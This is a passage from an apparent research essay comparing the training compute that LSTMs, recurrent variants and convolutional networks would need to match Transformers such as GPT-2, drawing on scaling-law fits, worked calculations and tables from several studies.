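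"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" does not report how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. Size is a reasonable stand-in for compute here, since both kinds of network use each weight about once for every token they read. But the paper compares losses at equal size, and the backtest needs the difference in compute at equal loss. The results also don't show whether a much larger LSTM would keep improving past the hundredth token, where the tested LSTMs level off. If larger LSTMs level off at the same place, no amount of compute will bring one to GPT-2's average loss. If the levelling-off point moves with size, a finite compute multiplier exists, but it could be very large.

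### A controlled comparison at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT designed the most direct test of whether the gap grows. They published it in November 2025, and the figures here come from the latest revision.

The experiments used three families of network, all trained on C4, a large public collection of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. The LSTM has a single layer and mostly follows a 2017 recipe by Gábor Melis and colleagues, chosen to represent strong practice from just before the Transformer. One change in the LSTM's favour was to leave out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small data set. There is little risk of memorisation with so much web text, and a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout, compared with 6.5 with it. The "modern" Transformer has components that were standard by the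 early 2020s. The "retro" Transformer replaces four of them with older equivalents to approximate the 2017 design.

The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For every model family, short runs at each of 11 widths compared eight learning rates, and the results determined the rate for the full runs. The experiments also included two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and improved more slowly with compute.

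Each training run gives a curve of loss against compute. For each family, Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. They then fitted L = E + A·C^(−a) to these points, using the same floor of E = 1.9 for all three families.

| Network | A | Scaling exponent a | Excess loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
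| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The LSTM improves more slowly with added compute than either Transformer, so its compute disadvantage grows as the target loss falls. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. A network at either loss is a poor language model by any practical standard. At the higher loss, its uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice among 200 equally likely tokens, and at the lower loss, among 80.

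The larger figure involves a little extrapolation, because an LSTM reaches the second level at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the fitted curve, beyond the compute of any LSTM tested. At 40 training tokens per parameter and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the biggest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the biggest Transformer about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Beyond that, the estimates depend entirely on the curves. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. They assume that the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year and reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, which would put 2017 at roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

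The figure of 352 is not quite comparable with the others, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated it for a retro Transformer whose developers divided their compute inefficiently. They assumed the developers followed 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues to put most of any extra compute into larger networks and relatively little into more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow in step. Dividing the compute that way makes the Transformer another 3.7 times as efficient at this budget, so an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match it.

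Including later improvements, they estimate a total efficiency gain over the LSTM of 3,360 times at the 2023 budget. The first version of the paper gave 6,930. Much of the difference may come from the compute budget to which the results are extrapolated. In a summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, extrapolates to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, fifteen times the current version's endpoint. On the current fits, the larger endpoint alone would multiply the gap between the LSTM and the retro Transformer by about 2.5.

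### Why later changes to the Transformer show no such growth

The modern Transformer differs from the retro one in its activation function (the simple formula applied to each number inside a layer), in how it keeps those numbers in a stable range, in how it marks word order, and in the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that these changes together reduced the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by about a quarter, a 1.33-fold gain in efficiency.

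The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one by only about 11%. The same increase more than doubles the LSTM's disadvantage against the retro Transformer. After five tenfold increases, the modern Transformer's advantage would be 1.7 times as large and the LSTM's disadvantage about 44 times as large.

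The experiment doesn't explain why the exponents are so close, but the designs suggest a reason. None of the four changes alters the route information takes through the network. The newer components make training smoother or get slightly more out of each layer, which would help a small network about as much as a large one. Moving from an LSTM to a Transformer, by contrast, changes the route. A result on training procedures also fits this explanation. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, gave a gain of 1.67 in a small Transformer but left the exponent about the same.

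"No growth" here means negligible growth, and only between about 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP. The exponents differ by 0.004, which is small but larger than the statistical error of the fits. Gundlach and colleagues did not run separate scaling experiments for each of the four components.

### Estimates from translation

Estimates of the gap between Transformers and their predecessors before Gundlach and colleagues' came mostly from published results, not new training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) put the Transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as support for their own estimate of 77. The support is weaker than it looks, because the earlier estimate comes from the translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer, not from LSTMs or language modelling.

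That paper lists each system's training compute beside its BLEU score, which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with human ones. The lower figure, 20, comes from comparing the smaller Transformer, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as an English-to-French comparison, but in Vaswani and colleagues' table the older system's figure is for English to German. The upper figure, 50, comes from comparing the larger Transformer, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for English to French.

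In both cases the older system was an ensemble of convolutional networks, which are trained separately and translate together. Training the ensemble took eight times as much compute as training a single network of the same design, and it scored only about one BLEU point higher, so a single network is a fairer comparison for a single Transformer. For German, the smaller Transformer used a seventh of the compute of a single GNMT network, which is recurrent, and scored 27.3 to GNMT's 24.6. Because the Transformer also scored higher, GNMT would need at least seven times the Transformer's compute to match it.

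Sanderson and colleagues also classify the Transformer as an advance whose benefits appear mainly at large scale. In their own experiments they trained small GPT-2-type models but no LSTM, so the classification rests on earlier research and on their reasoning about how attention works. Josephson, a co-author, gives a wider range of 10 to 50 at large scale in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) and acknowledges that the group did not test its classifications at many sizes.

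Gundlach and colleagues also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The figure appears to come from an example that Ho and colleagues quote, the 61-fold saving against Seq2Seq that Hernandez and Brown reported. The calculation behind it is short. Seq2Seq took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller Transformer reached its level about 20% of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸:

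4 × 10¹⁹ / (0.2 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

The Transformer's saving against GNMT, a recurrent system that already used attention, was only 9-fold. A good part of the 61-fold saving therefore reflects improvements to recurrent systems before the Transformer, and Yudkowsky's terms allow those improvements.

### An estimate from published language models

Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 9.6, much lower than 60, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5. An earlier version of their paper gave 7.2. They compared 103 Transformers with 127 other language models, most of them recurrent, using published results on standard collections of text. After allowing for network size, training data and date, they found that a Transformer's loss was typically 5.4% lower. Loss falls so slowly with compute that the other models would need 9.6 times as much compute to make up even this small difference.

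The figure of 9.6 is for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, five times GPT-2's budget, they give 8.4, with an interval of 4.2 to 19.5. The gain barely changes over this thousandfold range of compute because they modeled the Transformer as multiplying the loss by one constant factor at every scale. Their method therefore could not have found the kind of growth that Gundlach and colleagues report. These estimates also do not control for passage length.

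Their estimate is best read as an average over the networks that people trained. The biggest budgets went almost entirely to Transformers, so the data contain few comparisons at a scale where a growing gap would be obvious. On the other hand, the people who published each LSTM wanted it to do well, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained theirs with a fixed recipe and an automatic search for one setting, which may have made the gap look larger than it was in practice.

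### The same pattern in speech

The best independent support for a growing gap comes from speech data. Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, trained LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The networks received the sound in slices of a hundredth of a second and had to predict the next slices, much as a language model predicts the next word. The two designs differed only in the part that carries information forward in time. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol scaled up their LSTMs in depth as well as width, and gave them some of the training aids that Transformers have.

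The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved faster with more compute. Doubling the compute cut the LSTM's excess loss (its loss above the fitted floor) by 10.9% and the Transformer's by 12.7%. Halving the excess loss took 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times as much for the Transformer. The same floor fitted both, which is some evidence that the LSTM was approaching the same limit, only more slowly.

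In the notation of the fits above, the exponents are 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Their ratio implies that the multiplier grows about 1.5 times for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply growth of 2.1 to 2.4 times in text. Both studies find that the multiplier grows with compute, but they differ on the rate. Over six orders of magnitude, growth of 1.5 times per tenfold increase gives a factor of 11, while 2.1 gives 86. One possible reason for the difference is that voice commands are short, so distant context matters less in them than in web pages.

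### The GPT-2 case, worked out

Training GPT-2 took very roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The standard training run of Kaplan and colleagues, with 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, would take a similar amount for a network of GPT-2's size, 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-2's design lies between the retro and the modern Transformer. For example, it has the older activation function but the newer placement of the normalization step, which keeps the numbers in range.

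By the fits of Gundlach and colleagues, a retro Transformer with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP has an excess loss of

74.9 × (2 × 10²¹)^(−0.089) ≈ 0.952.

An LSTM reaches the same loss with X FLOP, where 39.7 × X^(−0.067) = 0.952. Solving for X gives

X = (39.7 / 0.952)^(1/0.067) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 760 times GPT-2's compute. Against the modern Transformer, the same steps give about 1,700 times. For comparison, 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is around five times what GPT-3 took.

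According to the same fits, the LSTM that Yudkowsky described would reach a total loss of about 3.32 with twice GPT-2's compute. The retro Transformer would reach that loss with about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 1% of GPT-2's compute, and would reach 2.85 with as much compute as GPT-2.

These results depend heavily on the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues tested how making this difference 25% smaller or larger would change their total gain of 3,360 at the 2023 budget. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its experimental value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is a poor guide to the real uncertainty because the second method also shifts the curve away from the measured losses. The table applies the first method to GPT-2 by changing the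 LSTM's exponent.

| LSTM's exponent | Multiplier to match a retro Transformer at GPT-2's budget | Multiplier to match a modern Transformer at GPT-2's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0735 (difference 25% smaller) | 140 | 310 |
| 0.067 (as fitted) | 760 | 1,700 |
| 0.0605 (difference 25% larger) | 5,700 | 14,000 |

Even the smallest multiplier in the table is 70 times Yudkowsky's figure of 2. For the multiplier to fall to 2, the LSTM would need an exponent of about 0.098, higher than either Transformer's. It would have to start behind the Transformers and then improve faster than they do, and none of the comparisons in text or speech shows an LSTM doing that.

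The calculation assumes that OpenAI used GPT-2's compute as well as possible, which sets the target somewhat too high. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same 10 billion tokens many times, and a network learns less from repeated text than from new text. If a better-planned retro Transformer could have matched GPT-2 with a third of the compute, the LSTM's multiplier would fall from 760 to about 180.

The passages in the experiment were also far shorter than GPT-2's 1,024-token window, which probably favours the LSTM. They ended at 128 tokens, soon after the point where the LSTMs of Kaplan and colleagues had stopped improving. On 1,024-token passages the LSTM might have a higher floor than the Transformer, and the true multiplier could then be much larger than 760, or infinite. Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary in a separate check and got values close to 1.9 for all three families, but a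 check on short passages and small networks is weak evidence about a limit that would appear on long passages.

The greatest weakness of this estimate is how far it extrapolates beyond the data. GPT-2's budget is four orders of magnitude above the largest Transformer run in the experiment, and the LSTM that would match it is about seven above the largest LSTM run. The LSTM fit itself covers only about one order of magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The statistical error of the fit is small. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.001, its published margin, changes the answer by about a third. But this error only measures how well the curve fits the points in that range, and doesn't show whether the trend continues for another seven orders of magnitude.

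The curve may not continue unchanged. The largest LSTM has 20.5 million parameters, but about 19.3 million of them are in the table that translates between the network's internal numbers and its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Only 1.2 million are in the recurrent part. An LSTM trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have something like 100 billion parameters, and if it kept to one layer, nearly all of them would be in the recurrent part. Extrapolating the curve therefore means using networks in which the vocabulary table took most of the compute to predict networks in which it hardly matters, and the prediction could be wrong in either direction.

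Such an LSTM would also need far more text than GPT-2 had. At the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about two trillion tokens, some 200 times the size of GPT-2's training data. If Yudkowsky's test kept that data fixed, the LSTM would run out of text long before it ran out of compute, and it would fall further short of GPT-2.

The other estimates give lower multipliers for GPT-2, but still well above 2. If the measured gap of 7.9 grew only at the rate that Droppo and Elibol found in speech, it would be about 100 at GPT-2's budget. Ho and colleagues' model, which allows almost no growth, gives about 8, and its 90% interval at 10²² FLOP begins at 4.2. A multiplier that low would mean that the gap hardly widens between 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the modern Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient, and GPT-2's budget, which is about a million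 times larger. Both experiments that compared the exponents directly found that the gap widens with compute, so a multiplier in the hundreds is more likely than one below 10, though nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

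## Whether recurrent networks can catch up with better tuning or newer designs

The estimate that an LSTM would need hundreds of times GPT-2's compute depends on small, one-layer networks and a very long extrapolation. Other results suggest a smaller gap, or none. Two studies found that the choice of architecture hardly changed the scaling exponent, and a third found an LSTM improving faster than a Transformer. Since 2025, recurrent networks with billions of parameters have matched or beaten Transformers of the same size. But most of these networks contain parts invented after 2017, and the test in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* allows only a pre-Transformer design without such later techniques.

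### Scaling with data and scaling with compute

Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that report little change in exponent from one architecture to another. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for language, translation, images and speech on increasing amounts of data. They found that a better architecture lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that a translation Transformer and a hybrid of a Transformer and an LSTM gained about equally from extra data.

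Hestness and colleagues trained only recurrent language models, so we can't tell from their study how a Transformer would have compared. The hybrid that Bansal and colleagues tested was still half Transformer. Both studies also measured how error falls as data grows, but two architectures with the same exponent for data can have different exponents for compute.

Two architectures can learn equally well from extra text, yet one will fall further behind as compute grows if its size has to increase faster with the data. Suppose excess loss falls as D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens, as long as the network is large enough to use them, and that the size required, N, grows as D^s. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so compute grows as D^(1+s), and the exponent for compute is β/(1+s). If both architectures have β = 0.18, but the first has s = 1 and the second has s = 1.4, their compute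 exponents are 0.09 and 0.075. The second architecture's multiplier, meaning how many times the first's compute it needs to reach the same loss, then grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in the first's compute. An LSTM could well behave like the second architecture, because doubling its memory takes four times as many weights.

### An LSTM built for speed

*The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) compared a Transformer and an LSTM given equal training time on the same graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, was one of the researchers. Both networks learned from 158,577 books in passages of 512 tokens. The Transformer follows GPT-2's design. The LSTM has the same layout but replaces attention with a modified LSTM cell, called the quasi-LSTM or qLSTM.

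An ordinary LSTM has to work step by step because its gates depend on its own previous output as well as on the current word. The qLSTM computes them from the current word alone, which lets the card work out the gates for all positions at once. Only one step-by-step operation remains:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + u(t).

Here c is the memory, f the share of each number to keep, and u the new content. A program can write out several steps in advance. Over two steps, for example, c(t) = f(t) × f(t−1) × c(t−2) + f(t) × u(t−1) + u(t). The qLSTM uses this method to process blocks of 8 or 16 positions together. In a network of about 110 million parameters, this lets it process 11,143 tokens per second, compared with 1,462 for the ordinary LSTM.

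The table shows each design's best result for each time limit, measured in perplexity per byte of text. A perplexity of N means the model is as uncertain about the next byte as if there were N equally likely options.

| Hours on one card | GPT compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | GPT perplexity | qLSTM compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | qLSTM perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.77 | 2.262 | 0.24 | 2.518 |
| 12 | 1.54 | 2.197 | 0.41 | 2.463 |
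| 24 | 3.08 | 2.146 | 0.61 | 2.361 |
| 48 | 5.93 | 2.087 | 1.21 | 2.280 |
| 96 | 11.86 | 2.032 | 2.42 | 2.215 |

The GPT model won at every time limit, but the qLSTM improved faster. Stanić and colleagues extended both trends and found they would cross at about 50,000 hours. That is nearly six years on one graphics card and 520 times as long as the longest run.

The crossing point is very uncertain. In the fitted lines, perplexity falls by a fixed amount each time the hours double, which can't continue forever because perplexity per byte can't go below 1. A power law fitted to the same ten results puts the crossing near 600,000 hours. The qLSTM was also improving faster than the GPT model by a shrinking margin. Its perplexity fell by 0.102 between 12 and 24 hours, twice the GPT model's gain, but by only 0.065 between 48 and 96 hours, compared with 0.055 for the GPT model.

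### Hours against FLOP

The comparison is very different when measured in FLOP instead of hours. A qLSTM and a GPT model of about 110 million parameters need almost the same number of operations to process a passage, but the card processes 55,416 tokens per second with the GPT model and only 11,143 with the qLSTM, which leaves much of the card idle. In 96 hours, the GPT model therefore performs about five times as many operations. An ordinary LSTM would be 38 times slower than the GPT model.

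Interpolating between the GPT model's results at 6 and 12 hours suggests that it would have reached the qLSTM's best perplexity, 2.215, after about 10 hours and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The qLSTM took 96 hours and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 10 times as many hours but only 1.9 times as many FLOP. The GPT model also did better with 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP than the qLSTM did with 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which doesn't support Stanić and colleagues' claim that the qLSTM performs better per FLOP beyond about 2 × 10¹⁸.

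Still, a multiplier of 1.9 is close to Yudkowsky's figure of 2, at a budget about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-2's. The fits of Gundlach and colleagues give a multiplier of 68 for an LSTM against a 2017-style Transformer at the same budget. Part of the difference may arise because Stanić and colleagues chose models for the best result per hour, and a GPT model chosen for the best result per FLOP might have done better. The recurrent networks also differ greatly. The LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues has a single recurrent layer, while the qLSTM has up to 12, each followed by the kind of feed-forward layer that Transformers use to process each position separately. Much of the gap between a plain LSTM and a Transformer may therefore come from what surrounds the memory cell.

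The right unit depends on the question. Yudkowsky wrote about compute, and an LSTM does better when measured in FLOP than in hours or dollars. A laboratory deciding what to train in 2018 would have cared more about hours and dollars, and by those measures the ordinary LSTM's 38-fold speed disadvantage comes on top of any difference in learning.

### How much better tuning could help

Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for good settings at every size could narrow the gap or even change the trend, and note that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well. There is a precedent in the work of Gábor Melis and colleagues, whose 2017 recipe they used. Melis and colleagues had shown that ordinary LSTMs beat several newer recurrent designs once an automatic search had found good settings for all of them.

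The experiment tuned only the learning rate for each size, and another setting seems to have handicapped the LSTM. Training sent the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, although the passages were 128 tokens long. The LSTM could carry information further, but it wasn't directly trained to do so. The Transformer's error signal reached every earlier token in the passage.

Small improvements in an LSTM's loss can save a lot of compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.067, lowering excess loss by 10% through scaling alone takes 4.8 times as much compute. Leaving out dropout lowered one small LSTM's excess loss by about 13%, which would otherwise take 8 times as much compute. The results of Gundlach and colleagues already include that saving, but another change with a similar effect would lower the estimate for GPT-2 from about 760 times its compute to about 95 times.

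To reach Yudkowsky's factor of 2, tuning would have to do much more, lowering the LSTM's excess loss by about a third at every size. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the LSTM now has about 20% more excess loss than either Transformer, it would then have about 20% less. Better settings alone seem unlikely to achieve this. Settings that mainly helped large LSTMs could close the gap without giving small ones such a lead, but nobody has shown that such settings exist.

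Stephen Merity's 2019 paper *Single Headed Attention RNN* argued that the field might have gone a different way if more people had worked on recurrent networks. He added one attention head to an LSTM, where Transformers of the time used many in every layer, and trained it on a single graphics card in about a day. Without intensive tuning, it came near the leading Transformers on enwik8, a standard test made of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. This shows that a recurrent network could be competitive on a small data set, but GPT-2 was trained on about 400 times as much text. On a set as small as enwik8, models train on the same passages many times, so their ranking can depend on how well they avoid memorising them.

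### Recurrent networks with billions of parameters

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. Its co-authors include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. The paper compares 292 Transformers with 380 xLSTMs, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained with 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, a range that includes GPT-2's budget. The xLSTMs reached a lower loss than the Transformers throughout this range, so at GPT-2's budget an xLSTM needs less compute than a Transformer to reach the same loss (a matching multiplier below 1).

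The version they used replaces the LSTM's list of numbers with a matrix. For each token, the network adds the product of two lists, a key and a value, to the matrix. It later multiplies the matrix by a query to retrieve the values stored under similar keys. The old contents of the matrix do not affect the gates or the new entry, so training can process many positions in parallel.

Much of the xLSTM's advantage comes from the length of the passages in the main experiments, which was 8,192 tokens. Attention takes a lot of compute at that length. The xLSTM uses less to combine information from different positions, so it can have more parameters for the same total compute. Beck and colleagues found that the best Transformers and xLSTMs for each amount of compute fall close to a single line when they plot loss against size, and they suggest that the xLSTM does better because it can be larger.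 At GPT-2's width, attention would add about 43% to the compute for the network's weights with a window of 8,192 tokens, but only 5% with GPT-2's window of 1,024. The xLSTM would therefore save much less compute in a copy of GPT-2's training run.

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) stayed closer to the old designs. They trained networks with up to 7 billion parameters, using variants of the LSTM and of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM from 2014. The obstacle to training such networks in parallel had always been that each step depends non-linearly on the one before. They treat all the steps in a passage as one large system of equations. They start with a rough guess for every memory state, measure how far each guess is from satisfying the equations, and correct all the guesses together with Newton's method, which replaces the equations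 with linear ones near the current guess. A computer can solve each chain of linear equations in parallel, in about 11 rounds for a passage of 2,048 tokens. In practice, three corrections were enough.

The method is up to 665 times faster than working through the passage step by step. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 715 milliseconds for the LSTM variant and 520 for the Transformer, a far smaller gap than the factor of 38 in the Languini experiments. But the method doesn't improve the network itself, because methods of this kind reproduce whatever the underlying recurrent network would have computed, including its weaknesses (*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, 2026).

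Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the cells. In an ordinary LSTM, every number in the memory can influence every other at each step. In their version, ParaLSTM, each part of the memory depends only on its own past, and the feed-forward layers mix the parts. The table gives their perplexities per token, with training compute calculated from the numbers of parameters and tokens.

| Model size | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU |
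|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 |
| 1.4 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 |
| 2.9 billion | 1 × 10²¹ | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 |
| 7 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 |

At the smallest size, ParaLSTM would need about 1.7 times the Transformer's compute to match it. It is ahead from 2.9 billion parameters up, and GPT-2's compute budget lies between the last two rows. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend. However, the recurrent models had two components that the Transformer lacked, a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a gated normalization layer. Both come from Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023. The experiment compares two complete models, so it can't show how much the LSTM cell contributed.

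### Which of these networks the rule allows

None of the networks that come close to a Transformer strictly passes Yudkowsky's rule, but some miss by much less than others.

| Network | Parts from after 2017 | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM with one attention head | The LAMB optimizer (2019) | Not quite, but an older optimizer could replace LAMB |
| qLSTM | GPT-2's layout (2019), tokenizer software (2018) | Not quite: the cell is old enough, but the layout isn't |
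| xLSTM | The memory cell itself (2024) | No |
| ParaLSTM and ParaGRU | Mamba's convolution and normalization (2023), a Transformer layout from 2024 | No, though the cells use ideas that existed by 2017 |

The training data are also too recent in the last three cases. The Newton-based training method is newer than 2017 too, but this matters little to a test that counts FLOP, because someone could run the same network one step at a time, given enough time.

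The xLSTM most clearly fails the rule, since its advantage comes from its new cell. The qLSTM is the hardest to judge. James Bradbury and colleagues proposed quasi-recurrent networks in 2016, and the residual connections and layer normalization that make deep networks trainable date from 2015 and 2016. A researcher in early 2017 could have stacked a dozen such layers and added attention. The rule's wording would allow that network, and it would be much stronger than the single-layer LSTM behind the estimate of 760. That estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the best recurrent network of 2017 would need. A multiplier in the tens or lower is plausible, though nobody has trained such a network at GPT-2's scale.

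### What equal loss can hide

Two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. A Transformer can look up a name or a number exactly as it appeared, but a recurrent network has to discard some information before later text shows what is needed. This difference has little effect on average loss because few tokens depend on exact recall. If one token in 200 depends on it, and the recurrent network's loss is 4 higher on those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.02 and its perplexity by 2%.

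*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs under unusually equal conditions. All the models saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order and had the same layout apart from the part that combines information across positions. The larger models had 7 billion parameters, with about 1.1 billion active for any one token. At this size, a GRU reached a perplexity of 14.80 on Wikipedia text, against 14.94 for the Transformer. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage on which GPT-2 set a record, the GRU got 43.94% right and the Transformer 43.90%. In models with 410 million parameters, the GRU was well behind on LAMBADA, with 26% against 33%.

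On tasks that require finding information in a real document, the GRU and an even simpler recurrent network scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two newer recurrent designs that store a matrix. Mishra and colleagues note that networks of this newer kind are still worse than Transformers at retrieval. A GRU can therefore match a Transformer's perplexity and still be much worse at using information in its input. The tie in perplexity is also a little doubtful, since all the models used the same learning rate and the Transformer might have done better with one tuned for it.

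Mishra and colleagues blame the GRU's small memory. A GRU stores its memory as a list of numbers, and its weight matrices grow with the square of the list's length. A matrix memory can hold far more with about the same number of weights. They tested this with a new network, M²RNN, which has a non-linear update like the GRU's but stores a matrix. It cut perplexity from 25.80 to 22.92 at 410 million parameters and from 14.80 to 13.80 at 7 billion. The improvement supports their explanation, but language modellers did not widely use matrix memories until after 2017.

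Danieli and colleagues found a similar mismatch between loss and ability at 2.9 billion parameters. ParaLSTM's perplexity was slightly better than the Transformer's, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it scored 27% on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, against the Transformer's 37%. Guessing would give 25%. The deficit was gone at 7 billion parameters, where ParaLSTM scored 42% and the Transformer 40%. They also tested single-layer versions of their models on a simple recall exercise, in which the network reads pairs of items and later has to supply the second item when it sees the first. The recurrent networks solved it perfectly with the added convolution and the other components around the cell, but couldn't solve it at all without them.

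Results on the books that Stanić and colleagues kept out of training also point to this problem. On ordinary test books, the qLSTM had a better perplexity after 96 hours than the GPT model had after 6 hours, 2.215 against 2.262. But it was behind on books about Java programming, a subject removed from the training data, with 2.324 against 2.264, and on statistics books. Such books repeat unfamiliar terms and patterns, so a network that can refer back to them exactly should have an advantage. The qLSTM kept its lead on three other held-out collections, including one of French-language lessons, so this evidence is weaker than the retrieval scores.

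There is less reason to think that recurrent networks are worse at learning from examples in the prompt. At 7 billion parameters, going from no examples to ten raised ParaLSTM's OpenBookQA score by 3.4 points and the Transformer's by 2.8. On a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to, five examples lowered ParaLSTM's score by 1.4 points and raised the Transformer's by 0.6. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either design. The tasks also mostly test knowledge a model already has, and learning a new rule from the prompt would be a harder test.

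Recurrent networks can also do some tasks that are difficult for Transformers. On parity, the task of determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, the single-layer ParaLSTM and ParaGRU scored 100%, while the single-layer Transformer scored 53%, little better than guessing. A recurrent network can solve this task by storing just one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a one.

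Combining recurrence and attention gives better results than either alone. When Mishra and colleagues made one layer in eight an attention layer, M²RNN's perplexity at 7 billion parameters fell from 13.80 to 13.00. They think the attention layers take over exact recall. They did not try this with a GRU or an LSTM. Yudkowsky's rule allows attention, so a deep LSTM could include a little, which would probably give it a better chance than a plain LSTM of matching GPT-2's abilities as well as its loss.

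## Convolutional networks in language and in vision

Yudkowsky's first case also allows a convolutional network, but nobody has trained one to GPT-2's level. In smaller tests, convolutional language models performed about as well as small Transformers but fell behind as compute grew. In image classification, however, convolutional networks have matched Transformers when trained with more compute than GPT-2.

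### How a convolutional language model sees context

A stack of L layers whose filters are k tokens wide covers L(k − 1) + 1 tokens, and nothing earlier can affect the prediction. With filters five tokens wide, covering GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens would take 256 layers. Dilated convolutions need far fewer layers because they leave gaps between the positions a filter reads. If the filters are four tokens wide and the spacing grows fourfold with each layer, five layers cover 1,024 tokens.

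Even with a window that wide, the network can't look up earlier words as attention does. A filter applies the same weight to the word three places back, whatever that word is. Attention can find a name by its content, whether it appeared 300 or 700 words ago. In a convolutional network, information about the name has to pass up through several layers along a route that depends on the distance.

### The best convolutional models before the Transformer

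Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, set a record on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. Each layer of their network applies two sets of filters to its input X:

h = (X∗W + b) ⊗ σ(X∗V + c).

Here ∗ is convolution, ⊗ multiplies two lists number by number, and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. The second set of filters therefore acts as a gate on the first, much like the gates in an LSTM. The table compares perplexities on WikiText-103 and on Billion Word, a dataset of shuffled sentences totaling nearly a billion words.

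| Test | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Billion Word, one graphics card | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| Billion Word, larger runs | 31.9 (8 cards, 2 weeks) | 30.6 (32 cards, 3 weeks) |
| WikiText-103, one graphics card | 44.9 | 48.7 |
| WikiText-103, four graphics cards | 37.2 | none listed |

The convolutional network outperformed the LSTM on a single GPU, and in the larger runs it came close to the LSTM with a sixth of the GPU time. Dauphin and colleagues added a note to their results that a newer LSTM had since done better, reaching a perplexity of 23.3 on Billion Word with eight GPUs.

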